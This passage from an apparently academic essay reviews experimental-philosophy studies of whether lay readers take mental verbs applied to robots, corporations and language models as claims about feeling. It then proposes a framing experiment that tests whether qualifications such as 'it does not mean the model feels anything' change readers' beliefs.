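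Sytsma has since come to doubt this explanation. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, he proposes instead that people think of colours as things in the world and pains as things in the body. On this view, Jimmy can see red because the red is on the box, but it can't feel pain because there is no pain in its metal arm. When Sytsma asked participants why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical or not biological.

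The most prominent objection is that "saw red" is ambiguous. Participants may have meant that Jimmy detected the colour, and chosen "saw" because they weren't offered a better word. In *You, Robot*, Fiala, Arico and Nichols tested this by letting people select every statement that seemed right from a list including "detected green", "saw green" and "identified the green box". Only 7 of 25 participants (28%) said that Jimmy saw green, compared with 16 of 28 (57%) for Timmy.

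The result for Timmy is strange, since he is a sighted student who has just picked out a box by its colour. Only half of the participants even said that he detected green. Sytsma suspected that the list itself was putting people off, and ran four further studies:

- Repeating the study with 90 people and a blue box, he found that 42% said Jimmy saw blue.
- When he changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", to match the other options, slightly more than half agreed.
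- When he moved "saw" to the top of the list and "detected" further down, the share rose again.
- When he removed "detected" altogether, a clear majority said that Jimmy saw the box.

He takes this as evidence that people do attribute seeing to the robot, since they could have chosen "identified" or "located" to say the same thing. But the last step can also support his critics. If agreement with "saw" rises when "detected" is no longer available, some people may be using "saw" in place of "detected". Either way, none of the options lets people say whether the robot experiences anything.

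Who is right may not matter much for the debate about AI wording, because on both readings people accept a mental verb without attributing suffering. If they use "sees" to mean "detects", they are understanding the verb functionally. If they think that Jimmy really has visual experiences, they still deny that it can be hurt.

These answers also don't seem to be careless first reactions. People who did better on a short test of whether they question intuitive but wrong answers were no more or less likely to say that Jimmy saw blue. A majority also said so when Sytsma and Machery made the story hard to read so that participants had to read it slowly. Overall, people still said that Jimmy saw but did not feel pain when it had a face with changing expressions.

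### Signs of agency

Other experiments suggest that people don't separate acting from feeling so sharply. In *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011) propose that simple features, such as eyes, distinctive movements or interactive behaviour, automatically lead people to see something as an agent. This then inclines them to attribute conscious states to it, including pain.

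They tested this by asking participants to decide as quickly as possible whether various things, including insects, plants and vehicles, could feel pain, happiness or anger. With more time, people might overrule their first reaction. The model predicts that people will take longer to deny that an insect feels anger, because they must first overcome an inclination to say yes. The results fitted the predictions, and participants were more willing to attribute feelings to insects than to plants, vehicles or natural objects that move.

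However, insects are also animals, and many people have some reason to think that animals can feel, so comparing insects with plants and cars can't show that eyes or movement matter apart from this knowledge. The experiment also used things people could recognise, not descriptions of what an unfamiliar system does, so it doesn't show whether reading that a chatbot "decides" has the same effect as seeing something with eyes move around.

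Jimmy seems to be a counterexample, since it moves and responds to instructions but people deny that it feels pain. Fiala and colleagues reply that a fast, automatic process inclines people to attribute feelings to Jimmy, but a slower one overrules it because people believe that robots can't feel. This would also explain why people hesitate to insult a chatbot that they don't think is conscious. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory can now explain both why people attribute pain to a robot and why they don't. Testing it requires a measure that can detect whether people who deny that a robot feels pain were first inclined to say it does, which is what the reaction times were meant to do.

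The experiment on Corion, the fictional assistant, is better evidence that agency suggests feeling. Readers inferred sentience from Corion's autonomy unless the text also told them whether it had feelings. Knobe and Prinz found something similar with an enchanted chair. Participants read that a sorceress had given the chair a mind, and that it now thinks, plans, makes requests and complains when people don't carry them out properly. Asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, they gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. The story wasn't purely about thinking, since a chair that complains seems dissatisfied, but it never said that the chair had feelings.

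Readers already know that companies like Acme don't suffer, and they have firm views about simple machines like Jimmy. They know only what the story tells them about the enchanted chair and Corion, so they fill in the gaps. This is only a pattern across studies that differ in many ways, but if it's right, mental words will most influence people who don't yet have a clear idea of what AI is. People who already think of a chatbot as a machine will understand "it wants" much as they do when it's said of Acme.

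### Calculates, knows, wants, is afraid

The verbs people use for AI differ a good deal in what they imply, and one explanation is Shevlin's distinction between shallow and deep mental states. In his terms, a concept is shallow if it applies to anything that behaves in the right way, whatever is going on inside. A deep concept also requires a particular kind of mechanism.

One of his examples is mental imagery. People with aphantasia report having little or no mental imagery, but can still do tasks that normally involve it, such as rotating objects in their heads. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind, so the concept seems to require more than performance. He makes the same point with verbs of movement. English speakers say that birds and aeroplanes both fly, even though their methods differ, but don't usually say that a submarine swims. On this view,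 "believes" is more like "fly", while "is nauseous" is more like "swim".

"Calculates" and "knows" seem unlikely to be heard as claims about feeling. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the companion video experiment, sorted 40 capacities into Weisman and colleagues' categories of body, heart and mind. Among participants who watched no video, "knowing things" ranked third of the 13 mind capacities, and "doing computations" ranked highest of the 12 heart capacities, though it is an odd fit for a category that includes pride and embarrassment. Across all participants, the mind capacities averaged 4.68 out of 7.

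It is less clear whether people hear "wants" as a claim about feeling. Weisman and colleagues' participants grouped "having desires" with body and "working toward a goal" with mind. In the newer ratings, the body category averaged only 1.66, and "having desires" ranked just below "being conscious" and "experiencing joy". But people found it natural to say that Acme "wants to change its corporate image".

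The difference may lie in the grammar. Readers can take "Acme wants to change its image" as a statement about plans because it includes an aim, whereas "Acme has desires" includes none and suggests an inner life. In the experiments on "upset", adding the court's ruling made the sentence sound much more natural for a company, which fits this idea. If the same applies to AI, "the model wants to finish the task" should suggest less feeling than "the model has wants of its own". A framing experiment could test this by varying only the phrase that follows the verb.

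"Is afraid" is the hardest case. In the ranking by Chen and colleagues, "experiencing fear" came near the bottom of the body category, just above love, tiredness and hunger. But "experiencing" already draws attention to feeling, so the ranking doesn't show how people would understand "the model is afraid of being shut down". Reuter and Díaz argue in *Distinguishing the Phenomenal from the Cognitive* that people distinguish emotional feelings from emotions as a whole, which would allow for an emotion that nobody feels. Reuter's review of the field, *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, even includes the claim that people widely accept the idea of unfelt pains, such as an injured player's pain that goes unnoticed until the end of the match.

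Readers may still take "functional fear" to mean felt fear. A person with an unnoticed pain can feel pain at other times, and readers may treat unfelt fear as a temporary exception in a being that normally feels it. The studies of human emotion can't show whether people would accept the stranger idea of a system that has fear but never feels it.

### Do people mean the verbs literally?

A sentence can sound natural without being literally true, as when someone says a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. Knobe and Prinz asked how natural their sentences sounded, so their results can't show whether anyone believes that a company really knows or wants things.

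Adam Arico and colleagues asked the question more directly in an unpublished study. They gave people plainly figurative sentences, such as "Einstein was an egghead", and literal ones, such as "Carpenters build houses", along with sentences about the mental states of people and organisations. Participants rated each sentence from 1 ("figuratively true") to 7 ("literally true"), and tended to treat sentences such as "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literally true.

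People who said that corporations want tax cuts might have meant that the people who run them do. *The Group Knobe Effect* presents evidence that people's judgements about a group's intentions are not shorthand for judgements about its members' intentions. But Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, question whether people draw a sharp line between thoughts, which almost anything can have, and feelings, which require the right kind of body. They focus on experiments that asked how apt sentences attributing these states to groups seem, the kind of measure that Knobe and Prinz used. The ambiguity about whose thoughts are meant is less serious for chatbots, because a chatbot has no members, although someone might mean what its developers want.

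People can take mental words about AI literally without thinking the AI is conscious, though critics of mentalistic wording sometimes assume otherwise. Shevlin describes three ways of thinking about AI minds that show why. These are philosophical positions on whether mental words are appropriate, not findings about the public, but a reader could hold any of them.

On the **mindless machines** view, language models don't know anything, and people shouldn't say that they do. A common argument for this view is that a model only predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that almost any complex system has several correct descriptions. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the method it uses and the physical parts that carry out the method. For example, a person's sense of temperature depends on nerve cells that fire at different rates, but people still say that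 she noticed the cold. Similarly, describing a model as predicting words doesn't by itself rule out describing it in psychological terms.

According to the **mere roleplay** view, mental words are useful for describing chatbots but not literally true. The view builds on Shanahan and colleagues' proposal to treat the chatbot as playing a character. Shevlin's main objection is that fiction normally has a real mind behind it. An actor's character, for example, sounds angry because the actor intends it to. If no mind is behind the chatbot's character, the view's defenders must explain in some other way why the character behaves so consistently, takes in new information and uses tools.

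On the **minimal cognitive agents** view, which Shevlin finds promising, some mental words may be literally true of language models. A model might have something like beliefs, desires and intentions, but perhaps little else. Shevlin treats belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence and how widely it affects other thoughts. A model's "beliefs" might resemble ours on some dimensions but not others, since many of them last only as long as a conversation and carry no emotion.

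Because people can take the third view, a survey showing that most of them mean such verbs literally wouldn't show that they believe AI is conscious. Someone who speaks figuratively about a chatbot's knowledge might still suspect that it suffers. Peters's taxonomy sorts people by how committed they are to a claim, but researchers also have to find out which claim that is.

Shevlin suggests that chatbots may be justified in claiming shallow states, such as beliefs and desires, but not deep ones, such as emotions and bodily sensations. This works only if users hear "I want" as a claim about goals rather than feelings. Because people respond so differently to "has desires" and "works toward a goal", the second phrase may be safer.

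### Adding a qualification

Researchers often add a qualification to prevent misunderstanding, as Kang and Kim do for their models' "judgments". Showing lay readers the same claim with and without the qualification would test whether this works, but the experiments on rewritten articles, companion videos and Corion didn't do this.

The closest precedent is the depression study, in which a stockbroker defines "depressed" before applying the word to Acme Corporation. His definition doesn't mention feelings, and Acme meets it. Students' average rating of how natural "Acme Corporation is depressed" sounded was at the midpoint of the scale, lower than we would expect if they had simply adopted the definition. Sytsma and Machery suspect that the students saw it as a technical definition that differed from their own use of the word, and that some were more willing than others to go along with it.

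This suggests that readers may keep the everyday meaning of "fear" or "introspection" in mind even when a paper defines the word functionally. It doesn't show that they will conclude that the system feels something. In the depression study, the everyday meaning seems to have made people less willing to accept the sentence, not more willing to believe that Acme was miserable. Readers of an AI paper might likewise decide that the researchers are exaggerating.

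A qualification could also work by explaining the mechanism. Adleberg argues in *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged* that we are unlikely to understand a system as an agent when we understand it as a mechanism. If so, a sentence about how information moves through a model might reduce attributions of feeling more than a plain statement that the model has no feelings. However, the machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiment explained word prediction and did not lower people's ratings of language models, which gives some reason for doubt. A plain denial did seem to work for Corion, though only for a fictional product.

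### A direct test

An experiment could use the term "global workspace", which comes from a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and information becomes conscious when it is broadcast to all of them. A researcher who reports a global workspace in a language model may mean only that some information becomes available throughout the system. But supporters of the theory would see that as a reason to take the possibility of consciousness seriously, so it would matter whether the researcher said that the claim was only about the availability of information.

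Participants would read a short summary of a finding, identical except for one term and one added sentence. These are invented examples:

- **Plain term:** "The model has a shared channel. Information that enters it becomes available to the rest of the system."
- **Mental term:** "The model has a global workspace. Information that enters it becomes available to the rest of the system."
- **Qualification:** "This describes how information moves through the model. It does not mean that the model feels anything."

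Each term would appear with and without the qualification, which makes four groups. One group would read the plain term with the qualification because the qualification could lower ratings of feeling simply by being a denial. If it lowers them equally after both terms, it is changing beliefs people already had rather than correcting a misunderstanding of "global workspace".

Most lay readers won't have heard of a global workspace and may think the term refers to an office. The researchers should repeat the experiment with more familiar words, comparing "monitors its own internal states" with "introspects", and "a state that makes it avoid risky answers" with "a functional form of fear". I expect "fear" to have the largest effect on perceived feeling, because it is the only one of these phrases that names an emotion.

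The researchers should first ask participants whether the text's authors said that the model feels anything, said that it doesn't, or didn't say either way. Then they should ask what participants themselves believe. A reader can understand the claim correctly and still disagree with it, so a single question about consciousness would mix up what readers understood with what they believe.

For participants' own beliefs, useful measures would include:

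- the probability that the model feels anything at all
- its capacity for pain and pleasure, rated alongside an ant and a rock
- its capacity to plan, remember and use information
- a short explanation of their answers in their own words

The questions should not rely on the word "experience". In *'Experience', Ordinary and Philosophical*, Sytsma and Fischer studied how people use the word in large collections of text and found that outside academic writing it mostly refers to knowledge or to events, as in "ten years' experience". Someone who says a language model has a lot of experience could mean only that its developers trained it on a lot of text.

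The two accounts of how people hear functional claims predict different results:

| Outcome | If readers keep function and feeling apart | If functional claims suggest feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Mental term, no qualification: planning and use of information | Same or higher than with the plain term | Same or higher than with the plain term |
| Mental term, no qualification: pain, pleasure and probability of feeling | Same as with the plain term | Higher than with the plain term |
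| Adding the qualification to the mental term | Changes beliefs about feeling no more than it does after the plain term | Lowers beliefs about feeling more than it does after the plain term |
| What readers think the authors claimed, without the qualification | Mostly "they didn't say" | Often that the model feels something |

Readers might also ignore the qualification, and ratings of feeling would then be higher with the mental term whether or not the qualification was included. The qualification could also backfire, because someone who had never connected a shared channel with feelings may start to wonder about them after reading a denial. If so, adding the qualification would raise ratings of feeling even with the plain term.

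The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups, researchers need about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people in each. For a small effect of d = 0.2, that is 392. Testing whether the qualification has a different effect after the two terms takes about twice as many per group, or roughly 3,100 people in total. A smaller study could easily find no effect and leave both accounts standing. The researchers should also decide in advance how small a difference would count as practically none, since readers who keep function and feeling apart would produce a null result.

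Researchers should then ask the same people again a week later. By then, some may remember that scientists found something like fear in a language model but have forgotten reading that the model didn't feel it.
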